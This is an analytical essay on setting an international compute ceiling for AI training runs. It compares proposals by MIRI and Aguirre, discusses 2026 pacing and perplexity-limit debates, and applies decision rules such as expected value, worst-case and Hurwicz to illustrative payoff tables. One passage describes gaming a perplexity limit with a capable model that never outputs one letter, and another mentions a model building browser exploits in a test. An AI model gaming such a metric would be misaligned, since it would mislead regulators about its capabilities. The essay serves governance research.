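# Minimax Regret and Robust Decision Methods for Choosing an AI Compute Ceiling

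## What a compute ceiling is and why its level is disputed

A compute ceiling is a legal limit on the amount of computation that any one AI training run may use. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two decimal numbers. To train a large model, a developer repeatedly adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model predicts its training data well. The model's training compute is the total number of operations this takes. These totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. An increase from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP is one order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, and an increase from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP is three orders of magnitude, or a factor of a thousand.

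Sixteen H100s, a common Nvidia data-centre chip, would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, according to *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. At the same speed per chip, 1,000 chips would get there in about 12 days, and 100,000 chips would take nearly four months to reach 10^27 FLOP.

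A compute ceiling prohibits training runs that use more than a set amount of compute. Milder rules let developers exceed a stated amount if they report the run or submit to inspection. Writers often call both "thresholds," but mistakes in setting them have very different consequences. A badly placed reporting threshold leads to needless paperwork or a missed inspection. A ceiling that is too low prevents people from getting the benefits of the prohibited models, and one that is too high lets somebody build the models it was meant to stop.

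A ceiling should stay below the danger onset, the smallest training compute at which a run yields an unacceptably dangerous system. In principle, if the negotiators knew the danger onset, they would only need to set the ceiling just below it.

A compute ceiling uses compute as a proxy for what people fear, which is a model's capabilities. MIRI says that limiting capabilities directly would be ideal, but that a developer learns them only after training, when a dangerous model may already be impossible to contain. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and an outsider can check it by monitoring chips. In *How to not build AGI*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) likens AI hardware to enriched uranium because it is scarce, expensive and hard to make, while software crosses borders at almost no cost. Compute is an imprecise proxy, though, because better data and algorithms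 let a small run match a bigger one. MIRI also concedes that the effect of compute used after the main training phase is poorly understood and that the rules for counting FLOP still need work.

### Two proposed ceilings

MIRI's Technical Governance Team has drafted an example of an international agreement to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, until someone can build it safely. The draft sets a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, above which a training run is illegal. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must declare the run and obtain approval in advance, and the governing body may monitor or pause it. MIRI set the lower threshold high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident.

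The draft also forbids more than 10^23 FLOP of post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a capable assistant. The agreement lets people keep using models made before it, even those that took far more than 10^24 FLOP to make. Without a separate limit on post-training, people could also keep improving those models a great deal.

This ceiling is a little below the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two openly downloadable models from 2025. MIRI estimates that a run that size costs around a million dollars. It set the ceiling far below the frontier even though it did not consider the frontier models of the time dangerous in the relevant sense. It wanted a margin partly because it was unsure where the danger begins, which it compares to driving through fog towards a cliff. It also wanted to allow for the year or two it expected an agreement to take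 to come into force, during which better algorithms would make each FLOP more productive. The parties could change the figure and make exceptions for things like medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

A worked example in an appendix to Aguirre's 2025 essay, Keep the Future Human, sets the training limit a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP. It also limits inference, which means running the finished model, to 10^20 FLOP per second. At the chip speed implied by MIRI's arithmetic, the inference limit equals about 100,000 H100s running at full speed. Aguirre argues elsewhere in the essay that a hard cap on training and a rate limit on inference would together probably prevent runaway superintelligence, though he grants that some powerful and dangerous systems might still get through.

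That concession explains part of the gap between the two numbers. Aguirre separates developments that governments must prohibit, chiefly a runaway to superintelligence, from powerful general systems that they must manage through strong institutions. His ceiling has to stop only the former. MIRI wants a ceiling that prevents anyone from ever training superintelligence "or an otherwise unacceptably dangerous AI", with a margin. It also notes that someone worried mainly about job losses might want a ceiling so low that no new model ever outperforms existing ones, though it does not adopt this stricter aim. The three aims imply different danger onsets, even for people who agree on how compute turns into capability.

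The two proposals also count compute differently. Keep the Future Human counts the compute used to train the original model as part of the total for any fine-tuned version (one trained further for a purpose). For a distilled model, which learns from the outputs of a larger one, it adds the larger model's compute. A developer who spent 10^24 FLOP distilling a model from a 10^26 FLOP teacher would therefore have to declare slightly more than 10^26. Discarded trial runs do not count. Rules like these can change a model's declared compute by two orders of magnitude, which is most of the gap between the proposed ceilings, so a ceiling is not a definite policy until its counting rules are specified.

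### Ceilings in the 2026 debate on pacing

A ban on training runs above a fixed size is one position in a wider debate that in 2026 has been called pacing. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction reach AI above a given level of capability. They wrote it a week after an open letter signed by over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing.

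Most proposals since then would not fix the size of a training run. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but he writes that pacing does not mean halting training. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for speed limits in law but still called a stop or a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, do propose a compute cap, but on the share of a company's computing that goes into making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year.

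Next to these, MIRI's ceiling is severe, since it would prohibit any new training run on the scale of 2026 frontier models. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took no more than 10^26 FLOP, according to a company statement relayed by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. Aguirre's ceiling would have stopped few if any of the company's models that year.

The proposal closest in form to a ceiling came from OpenAI on 22 November 2026. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wants developers to agree on common limits that none of them will cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes basing the limits on perplexity along with other measurements. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text, and a lower score means better prediction. The model reads a passage one token (a word or a piece of a word) at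 a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. If p_i is the probability it gave to the token that came next, the average of −log p_i over a test text is the cross-entropy loss, which is the logarithm of the perplexity.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that, by OpenAI's own figures, GPT-3.5 scored roughly 0.99 and the company's latest models score below 0.8. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and found that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before.

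One METR employee, speaking personally and quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), thinks perplexity is a much better basis for a limit than compute alone, because a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A perplexity limit captures that kind of progress, unlike a FLOP ceiling.

But perplexity has its own problems. It measures only pretraining, the first phase, in which models learn to predict text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply, points out that it does not depend on the later phase, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) objects that Anthropic's models split text into more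 tokens per word, which makes their per-token scores look better than OpenAI's even if the models predict text no better, though it allows that an adjustment is possible. A company could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a highly capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, so it passes any limit. They expect auditors to catch anything that crude and worry more about subtler versions, but they would still welcome the limit as one part of a larger regime.

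As Stanciuc notes, Pachocki gives neither a figure for the first limit nor a starting date. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but admits that he does not know what they will be. Larsen and colleagues avoid choosing a number by freezing perplexity at its current level for at least the next few months, arguing that slowing down now is right whatever the exact danger level. That is coherent for a short pause, but a lasting treaty needs a specific number and a justification for it.

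### Why the odds are not credible

Deep uncertainty means that the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities of the outcomes. Ordinary risk is different because the odds can be estimated from experience. An insurer cannot say whether a particular house will burn down, but two insurers with the same records of many past fires will quote similar odds. MIRI says of the danger onset that "nobody knows" how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence, an automated AI researcher or an AI with any other notable dangerous capability. It describes its own ceiling as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to train one with the algorithms and data that exist before the agreement.

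One might try to calculate the compute at which danger starts by using scaling laws, which relate the compute used in pretraining to the loss. AI companies use these laws to forecast the results of large training runs from small ones. In the simplest form, the loss is L = (C₀/C)^α, where C is compute and C₀ and α are constants fitted to experiments. If danger starts at some loss L*, its onset is the compute at which the curve reaches L*, and any probabilities for L* directly give probabilities for the onset.

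The calculation fails first because nobody has a value of L* to put into it. Loss alone doesn't show what a model can do in the world. Somebody would have to tie it to real abilities, for instance through benchmark scores, and then show that the benchmarks match real use, which MIRI calls notoriously difficult. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came almost three years apart but differ little in perplexity, a measure derived from loss, in OpenAI's data, so nearly all the progress between them came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. OpenAI admits that its test set was small, so the exact shape of the curve should be treated with some caution. Don't Worry About the Vase also quotes MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

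Even a decent estimate of the dangerous loss L* would not help much, because loss falls so slowly as compute grows. If α = 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of 11 percent. A forecaster who misjudges L* by 11 percent would therefore misjudge the compute at which danger begins by a factor of ten. A scaling law also holds only for fixed algorithms and fixed data quality, and both are improving quickly.

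The other way to estimate the odds is from past cases, but by MIRI's account no developer had yet trained a system that was dangerous in the relevant sense. A harmless run shows that, with that training recipe, danger begins at some higher level of compute, but not how much higher. The first observation to show where it begins would be a dangerous system, which the ceiling is meant to prevent. The judgment that a run was harmless may also be wrong, because tests are poor at bringing out everything a model can do.

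Economists call this an identification problem, meaning one that does not shrink as the sample grows. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) uses election polls as one example. Recent American polls commonly have response rates below 2 percent, and a bigger poll with the same response rate reveals nothing more about what the people who don't respond think. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 percent reply and 52 percent of those favour candidate A. A pollster who assumes nothing about the others can conclude only that A's support lies between about 1 and 99 percent. Assuming that the others differ from the respondents by at most 5 points narrows the range to about 47 to 57 percent, and assuming that they are just like the respondents gives exactly 52 percent.

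Sharper answers depend more on the assumptions behind them. Dominitz and Manski restate this as the Law of Decreasing Credibility, which Manski proposed in 2003. Under this law, a conclusion becomes less credible as its assumptions get stronger. Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for research that hides this tradeoff by reporting a sharp answer based on an assumption nobody has reason to believe. Dominitz and Manski make the same criticism of placing a subjective probability distribution over the unknowns, because there is commonly "little credible basis to choose a prior".

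Their paper is about missing data and does not discuss compute ceilings, but the danger onset fits the pattern closely. Most parties to a negotiation might accept the weak assumption that the onset lies somewhere between two widely separated powers of ten. Assigning a 20 percent chance to an onset below 10^26 is a strong assumption. It would make choosing a ceiling much easier, but almost nothing would oblige a sceptical government to accept it.

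A committed Bayesian would reply that every choice of a ceiling implies some odds, so honesty requires stating them. Stating the odds does let others see what a recommendation depends on, but it does not make the odds credible to them, and an international agreement needs the consent of people who start from different guesses. Two delegations that do the same arithmetic with different odds will arrive at different ceilings, and no evidence now available could settle which is right.

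### What a decision rule does

The choice of a ceiling can be analyzed even without probabilities for where danger begins. In Dominitz and Manski's terms, there is a set of available actions (the possible ceilings), a set of possible states of the world (the possible danger onsets), and a function that gives the value of each action in each state. The chooser has to fix the list of states in advance, which is an assumption, though a weaker one than assigning each state a probability. The first step is to eliminate every dominated action, meaning one for which some alternative does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Nearly everyone agrees on this step, but it does little to narrow the choice of ceiling. A limit of 10^27 does better than a limit of 10^24 if danger begins at 10^28, and worse if danger begins at 10^25 and the harm is large enough, so neither dominates.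 Dominitz and Manski say there is no single best way to choose among the remaining actions, only reasonable ways.

A decision rule takes the value of each action in each possible state of the world and returns a choice. Expected value weights each state by its probability, so it needs the probabilities that are missing here, but it is the standard against which people judge the other rules. The worst-case rule, also called maximin, picks the ceiling whose lowest payoff is highest. Minimax regret picks the ceiling whose largest shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest. Info-gap robustness starts from a best estimate and measures how wrong it can be before a ceiling fails a stated requirement. Imprecise probability replaces the single set of probabilities with a range of them. Robust decision making, a procedure from the research organisation RAND, tests policies against many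 possible futures, finds where they fail and revises them. No published study seems to apply any of these rules to a ceiling on training compute, so current proposals rely on informal argument about margins and caution.

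## Setting out the choice: ceilings, danger points and payoffs

All of these rules use the same kind of table, with a row for each ceiling and a column for each point at which danger might begin. Someone has to fill in the table before any rule can be used to choose a row, and much of the disagreement arises at that stage.

### Candidate ceilings

The worked example has seven candidate ceilings, from 10^24 to 10^30 FLOP, one order of magnitude apart. Each has an exponent x, from 24 to 30. The lowest candidate is MIRI's proposal, and x = 27 is the figure in Aguirre's appendix. A finer grid would suggest more precision than anyone has, though a treaty could name a ceiling such as 10^25.5 and the formula below would handle it.

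The highest candidate ceiling should be close to no limit, so that the table includes the option of doing nothing. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases of AI models, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably used more, since Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly an octillion (10^27) calculations. Epoch also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. At that pace, the largest run would grow from 10^27 to 10^30 FLOP in a little over four years, so a ceiling of 10^30 FLOP would not constrain anyone until about 2031.

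The ceilings in the lower rows would constrain people immediately. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated at 10^25 FLOP or more. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) dates the first known model above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3, to February 2025. It projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 depending on investment and how many developers train near the frontier.

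Most of these sizes are estimates. Where a developer discloses too little, Epoch often infers training compute from benchmark scores, though it could not do this for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3. When Epoch tested the method on models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is about a third of an order of magnitude, which matters little on a grid this coarse but could easily put a particular model on the wrong side of a legal threshold.

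Anthropic's 2026 models complicate the picture of ever larger training runs. Most took no more than 10^26 FLOP, according to Kaplan's article of 4 December 2026. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said on X that these included models that had pushed the frontier of capabilities, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article. In the same report, Kaplan attributes most of the current growth in capabilities to better algorithms. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even with no limit on its internal research. It would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

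The word "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN's post about the statement, points out that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, and he supposes about 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5. That is an outsider's guess, but it is consistent with what the company said. Either way, a ceiling of 26 looks less restrictive and less protective than it did when frontier work seemed to require at least 10^26.

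### Possible danger onsets

The columns need a range for the danger onset, θ, which nobody can set without first naming the danger. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* a controlled test in which GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. GLM 5.3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it. For a government whose main fear is cheap automated hacking, the danger already exists. The onset is no higher than the compute used to train GLM 5.3, and a ceiling on new runs could only prevent something worse.

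An automated AI researcher may be close too. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, the onset for that danger probably lies near the size of runs companies have already completed, around 26 or 27.

The onset of superintelligence is the hardest to estimate, because the only evidence is that it hasn't happened. Epoch estimated in 2025 that at least 324 models had probably been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. None of them was superintelligent, which is evidence against a very low onset with the training methods of the time. No evidence excludes an onset of 10^30 FLOP or more.

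In the example, θ can take any whole value from 24 to 30, a range wide enough to include the views behind both MIRI's ceiling and Aguirre's. However, the example treats "danger" as one thing. Negotiators worried about both hacking and superintelligence should draw up a separate table for each, because the harms differ in size as well as in the amount of compute at which they start.

Algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given capability, widens the range further. It includes gains from better training data as well as from better algorithms. Published estimates of its speed differ enormously:

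| Estimate | Fall in compute needed, per year | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), pretraining only, 2012–2023 | about 3-fold | 0.5 |
| Personal best guess of an essayist in Epoch AI's newsletter, post-training included | about 10-fold (80% interval 2 to 50) | 1.0 |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, median, 2023–2025 | 16-fold | 1.2 |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, weighted average, 2023–2025 | about 60-fold | 1.8 |

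The two highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several capability levels, its author fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median rate across these lines is 16-fold a year. The 60-fold figure is less reliable because it is an average that uses the author's subjective weights. The author's forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

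An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter reviews the literature and finds estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Its author calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his best guess might change from day to day. Developers rarely publish their training compute, benchmarks become too easy before they can reveal a long trend, and researchers often fit a line to a handful of models. One such fit implied a 30,000-fold improvement a year. A tenfold yearly gain also looks suspicious over longer periods. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold a year implies that DeepSeek-V3's recipe was about a million times more efficient, yet the two models are not very different in design. The essay attributes much of the gap to better data, and some of it to a few design changes that help more in larger runs.

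The right rate also depends on the capability. "Catch-up" progress is the speed at which later developers reproduce, with less compute, something that an earlier model could already do. It is the right measure for hacking ability, but a system nobody has built has no such record to estimate a rate from. Rates from before 2026 may also be out of date. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found for METR that improvement in OpenAI's pretraining loss has accelerated, although measures of capability have not sped up as much.

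A negotiator who treats every onset from 3-fold to 60-fold as possible is very uncertain about θ. If θ is 27 today and the treaty takes two years to come into force, θ could fall to about 26 or about 23.5 by then. The example ignores this drift by defining θ as the onset on the day the ceiling takes effect.

### Payoffs and the harm-to-benefit ratio

The payoff is the value of ceiling x when danger begins at θ:

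payoff = b(x − 24) − h · max(0, x − θ)

Here b is the benefit from each order of magnitude that the ceiling permits above 10^24, and h is the harm from each order of magnitude by which the ceiling exceeds the onset. The term max(0, x − θ) is that excess, which is zero when the ceiling is at or below the onset. The example sets b = 1 and h = 6. If the parties choose x = 27 and danger begins at θ = 25, the benefit is 3, the excess is 2, the harm is 12 and the payoff is −9.

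| Ceiling x | θ = 24 | θ = 25 | θ = 26 | θ = 27 | θ = 28 | θ = 29 | θ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | −5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 26 | −10 | −4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 27 | −15 | −9 | −3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 28 | −20 | −14 | −8 | −2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 29 | −25 | −19 | −13 | −7 | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| 30 | −30 | −24 | −18 | −12 | −6 | 0 | 6 |

In each column, the best ceiling equals the onset. Below the onset, raising the ceiling by one order of magnitude adds 1 to the payoff. Above it, each order of magnitude adds 1 in benefit and 6 in harm, for a net loss of 5.

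A payoff of 0 is the value of a 10^24 ceiling that does no harm, so it doesn't mean the policy is worthless. A ceiling equal to the onset counts as safe, as if the treaty had set the limit just below the onset. The formula also assumes that somebody will train right up to the legal limit. Nobody could do that for several years at the ceilings in the top rows, so the table counts their benefits and harms earlier than they could occur.

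The benefit term gives every tenfold increase in compute the same value. This is a reasonable starting point because researchers often plot capability as a straight line against the logarithm of training compute, but value to society need not follow capability scores. If Kaplan is right that a developer can stay at the frontier below 10^26, the benefit flattens out near that level, and the table overstates the benefit of high ceilings.

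Only the ratio of h to b affects the choice, because doubling both doubles every cell and leaves every comparison between ceilings unchanged. This harm-to-benefit ratio is 6 in the example, so the harm from one order of magnitude past the onset cancels the benefit of six permitted orders, the full width of the table. A ceiling of 30 therefore has a payoff of 0 when θ = 29. At a ratio below 1, the benefit of going past the onset would outweigh the harm, and the highest ceiling would be best for every θ.

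Nobody has measured the ratio, and 6 is only illustrative. A useful way to elicit a delegation's ratio is to ask how many tenfold increases in permitted compute it would give up to avoid going one tenfold increase past the onset of danger. A delegation thinking of human extinction might say thousands, and one thinking of a manageable rise in cybercrime might say two. A higher ratio lowers the negative payoffs and leaves the positive ones unchanged. At a ratio of 1,000, a ceiling of 25 still has a payoff of 1 if danger begins at 25 or later, but −999 if it begins at 24.

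### When any excess does the full damage

The formula above makes harm proportional to the excess, which suits a danger that comes in degrees. More capable hacking models find more flaws, and the damage adds up. Superintelligence may not work like that. If the first uncontrolled system is enough to ruin everything, then going past the onset by a little is as bad as going past it by a lot, and MIRI's image of a cliff in the fog is the right one. The second harm shape is a lump loss, L, which falls whenever the ceiling exceeds the onset, however small the excess:

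payoff = b(x − 24) − L if x > θ, and b(x − 24) otherwise.

With L = 18, chosen only so that the two shapes agree at an excess of three orders of magnitude, a ceiling of 27 pays as follows:

| Harm shape, ceiling 27 | θ = 24 | θ = 25 | θ = 26 | θ = 27 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, h = 6 | −15 | −9 | −3 | 3 |
| Lump loss, L = 18 | −15 | −15 | −15 | 3 |

The shape of the loss matters most for small mistakes. A ceiling 2.2 times too high, the average error in Epoch's inferred run sizes, exceeds the onset by about a third of an order of magnitude. The resulting loss is about 2 under proportional harm and the full 18 under the lump loss.

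With the lump loss, raising a ceiling that is already above the onset brings more benefit and no more harm. If danger begins at 24, a ceiling of 25 has a payoff of 1 − L and a ceiling of 30 has a payoff of 6 − L. When L is below 6, a ceiling of 30 beats even the safe ceiling of 24 in that column, so L has to be larger than 6 for the best ceiling to equal the onset in every column. This shape suits only an analyst who believes that all the damage is done once the ceiling passes the onset. Where that seems too strong, an analyst can combine the two shapes by subtracting a fixed loss for crossing the onset and a further amount for each order of magnitude beyond it.

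In terms of Aguirre's distinction, a runaway to superintelligence calls for a lump loss, and systems that are merely powerful call for proportional harm.

### Common errors in building the table

The most damaging error is to confuse raw compute with effective compute. Raw compute is the number of operations the chips perform, and a legal ceiling has to use it because inspectors can check it. Forecasters often use effective compute, which the essay in Epoch's newsletter defines as raw compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. If a forecaster says that danger begins at 10^28 effective FLOP, measured against 2023 algorithms, and efficiency improves tenfold a year, a developer in 2026 needs only 10^25 raw FLOP to reach the danger point. An analyst who compares a raw ceiling of 27 with the forecast of 28 will read a payoff of 3 from the table, but the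 correct column is θ = 25, where the payoff is −9.

Dividing by a conversion factor only partly solves the problem, because the factor changes with the size of the run. The same essay describes a study that compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the same lines to 10^23 gives a gain of over 20,000, but this is little more than a guess because it goes five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which one technique yields a 1.1-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP and a 4-fold gain at 10^25. Small tests can therefore understate a technique's gain near the ceiling. It is safer to state both x and θ in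 raw FLOP, for a named date and a typical run of about the size in question.

Post-training compute is easy to overlook, partly because the best-known scaling laws and the 3-fold estimate of progress describe pretraining alone. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on a broad index of capabilities and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), relaying Kaplan's article, reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses and scored about 130, 133 and 140. Comparisons between the two companies are rough because their losses come from different datasets and the testers ran the models in different configurations, but the comparisons within each company still support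 counting post-training compute.

Suppose the treaty in the example sets a ceiling of 26 but counts only pretraining. A developer spends 10^26 FLOP on pretraining and nine times as much on reinforcement learning, for a total of 10^27. The run is legal, but it puts the parties in the row for 27. If danger begins at 26 in total compute, they get −3 instead of the 2 they expected. Evidence about past runs also depends on how post-training is counted. According to backslashN, Anthropic has clarified that its figure of 10^26 includes post-training. Epoch's model counts treat DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because developers made R1 by post-training V3, so the counts miss improvements that come without a new base model.

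The last error is to consider too narrow a range of onsets. Suppose an analyst includes only θ = 26, 27 and 28. A ceiling of 26 then has a payoff of 2 in every column, always higher than the payoffs of 24 and 25, so the analyst discards both as dominated. This rules out MIRI's ceiling before the analyst has applied a decision rule. If the analyst adds back the column for θ = 24, the ceiling of 26 has a payoff of −10 there.

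The low end of the range matters more than the high end. The column for θ = 30 also covers every higher onset, because no candidate ceiling goes above 30 and the payoffs would be identical. But under proportional harm, an onset of 23 would make each cell 6 lower than in the column for θ = 24, and even MIRI's ceiling would have a payoff of −6. Distillation is one reason to take such low values seriously. The newsletter essay cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 percent of the teacher's training compute, a saving of one and a half orders of magnitude.

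A party that finds 23 credible should add the column, and should add lower ceilings too, since otherwise none of its options is safe. It should also be able to explain why the value is credible, because any range can be widened until every ceiling looks disastrous. The test for each extra column is whether a serious participant would defend it, with reasons, for the particular danger the ceiling is meant to stop.

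## Choosing by expected value or by the worst case

If the parties had odds for the danger onset that they all believed, they could choose the ceiling with the highest expected payoff. An analyst would multiply each payoff in a ceiling's row by the probability of its column and add the results. The table below does this for the simplest case, a one-in-seven chance for each onset from 24 to 30. It also gives each ceiling's lowest and highest payoffs, the only figures that some other rules use.

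| Ceiling x | Expected payoff, equal odds | Lowest payoff | Highest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.14 | −5 | 1 |
| 26 | −0.57 | −10 | 2 |
| 27 | −2.14 | −15 | 3 |
| 28 | −4.57 | −20 | 4 |
| 29 | −7.86 | −25 | 5 |
| 30 | −12 | −30 | 6 |

### The expected-value ceiling

A ceiling of 25 wins, though only just. Raising a ceiling from x to x + 1 always brings the benefit b. It also brings the harm h if danger begins at x or lower, because the extra order of magnitude then lies wholly past the onset. The expected change is therefore

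b − h · P(θ ≤ x),

where P(θ ≤ x) is the probability that the onset is at x or below. Raising the ceiling pays as long as that probability is smaller than b/h, which is 1/6 in the example, or 16.7 percent. At 24 it is 1/7, or 14.3 percent, so the parties should go up to 25. There it is 2/7, so they should stop. If ceilings and onsets can take any value instead of whole steps, the rule is to raise x until the probability that the onset lies below it equals b/h. Equal odds from 24 to 30 again give exactly 25.

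Operations researchers know this as the newsvendor problem. A newsvendor must decide how many papers to buy before she knows the demand. If each sale earns 1 and each unsold paper loses 5, she should keep adding papers until the chance that the last one goes unsold reaches 1/(1 + 5), again one in six. The ceiling corresponds to the number of papers she buys, and the onset corresponds to the demand. A ceiling one order of magnitude too low forgoes 1, and a ceiling one order of magnitude too high loses a net 5.

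To use the formula, the parties need to know only where the running total of their probabilities passes one in six, not every probability. Suppose one delegation puts 5 percent on an onset of 24, 5 percent on 25, 10 percent on 26 and 20 percent on each higher value. Its total passes one in six at 26, so its ceiling is 26. If another delegation puts 20 percent on 24, its ceiling is 24 regardless of how it spreads the rest.

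But the probability that matters falls as the stakes rise. At a harm-to-benefit ratio of 1,000, the delegations would have to agree on the compute at which the chance of danger reaches one in a thousand, and it is hard to see what evidence could support such an estimate. The expected-value method therefore requires the most precise knowledge of unlikely events when a mistake would be worst.

Assigning equal odds does not solve this problem. The principle of insufficient reason holds that someone who knows nothing should treat every possibility as equally likely, and Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls it "essentially arbitrary". The example supports his view. If the analyst adds a column for an onset of 23, every column gets one chance in eight, and the best ceiling drops to 24. If the analyst spreads the odds equally over the number of FLOP instead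 of over its powers of ten, nine-tenths of the probability lands between 10^29 and 10^30, and the best ceiling is about 29.2. An analyst who claims total ignorance about the same range can therefore recommend 25 or 29.2.

Regulators in other fields have the same problem. Cost-benefit analysis has been central to American rule-making since 1981, but according to Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022), it has a major blind spot in assuming that analysts can estimate the probabilities of harm with reasonable confidence.

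The lump loss, in which any excess over the onset does the full damage L, gives a cruder answer. If the onset is equally likely to fall anywhere between 24 and 30, each extra order of magnitude adds 1 in benefit and a one-in-six chance of triggering the loss, for an expected loss of L/6. Because this trade-off is the same at every step, the parties should set the ceiling at 24 if L is above 6 and at 30 if L is below 6. On the seven-column table, each step adds a one-in-seven chance, so the switch comes at L = 7. With L = 18, the ceiling is 24 in both cases.

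### The worst-case ceiling

The worst-case rule does not require probabilities. For every ceiling above 24, the lowest payoff is in the column where danger begins at 24, and each step up in the ceiling lowers that payoff by 5. A ceiling of 24 never has a payoff below 0, so the rule selects it.

This answer depends only on the lowest onset in the range. If the parties agree that danger cannot begin below 26, the lowest payoffs of ceilings 24 to 27 become 0, 1, 2 and −3, and the choice moves to 26. If they add an onset of 23 and a matching ceiling, the choice moves down to 23. The choice is the same whether the top of the range is 30 or 40, whether the harm-to-benefit ratio is 2 or 2,000, and whether the lowest onset has a probability of one half or one in a billion.

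Under a worst-case rule, whoever sets the lowest onset therefore sets the ceiling, and algorithmic progress gives them a lot of room to set it low. A worst-case chooser who accepts the 60-fold estimate as possible, even if very unlikely, has to plan for an onset that falls from 27 to about 23.5 before the treaty takes effect. Negotiators who want a strict treaty would do best to defend the lowest onset they can, and their opponents to attack it. That dispute would at least be about evidence, unlike a dispute over equal odds.

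### Mixing the best and worst cases

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise for people who find the worst-case rule too gloomy. The chooser gives a weight α, between 0 and 1, to each option's worst payoff and the remaining weight, 1 − α, to its best. In the example, a ceiling's best payoff is x − 24 and its worst is −5(x − 24), so its score is

(1 − α)(x − 24) − 5α(x − 24) = (x − 24)(1 − 6α).

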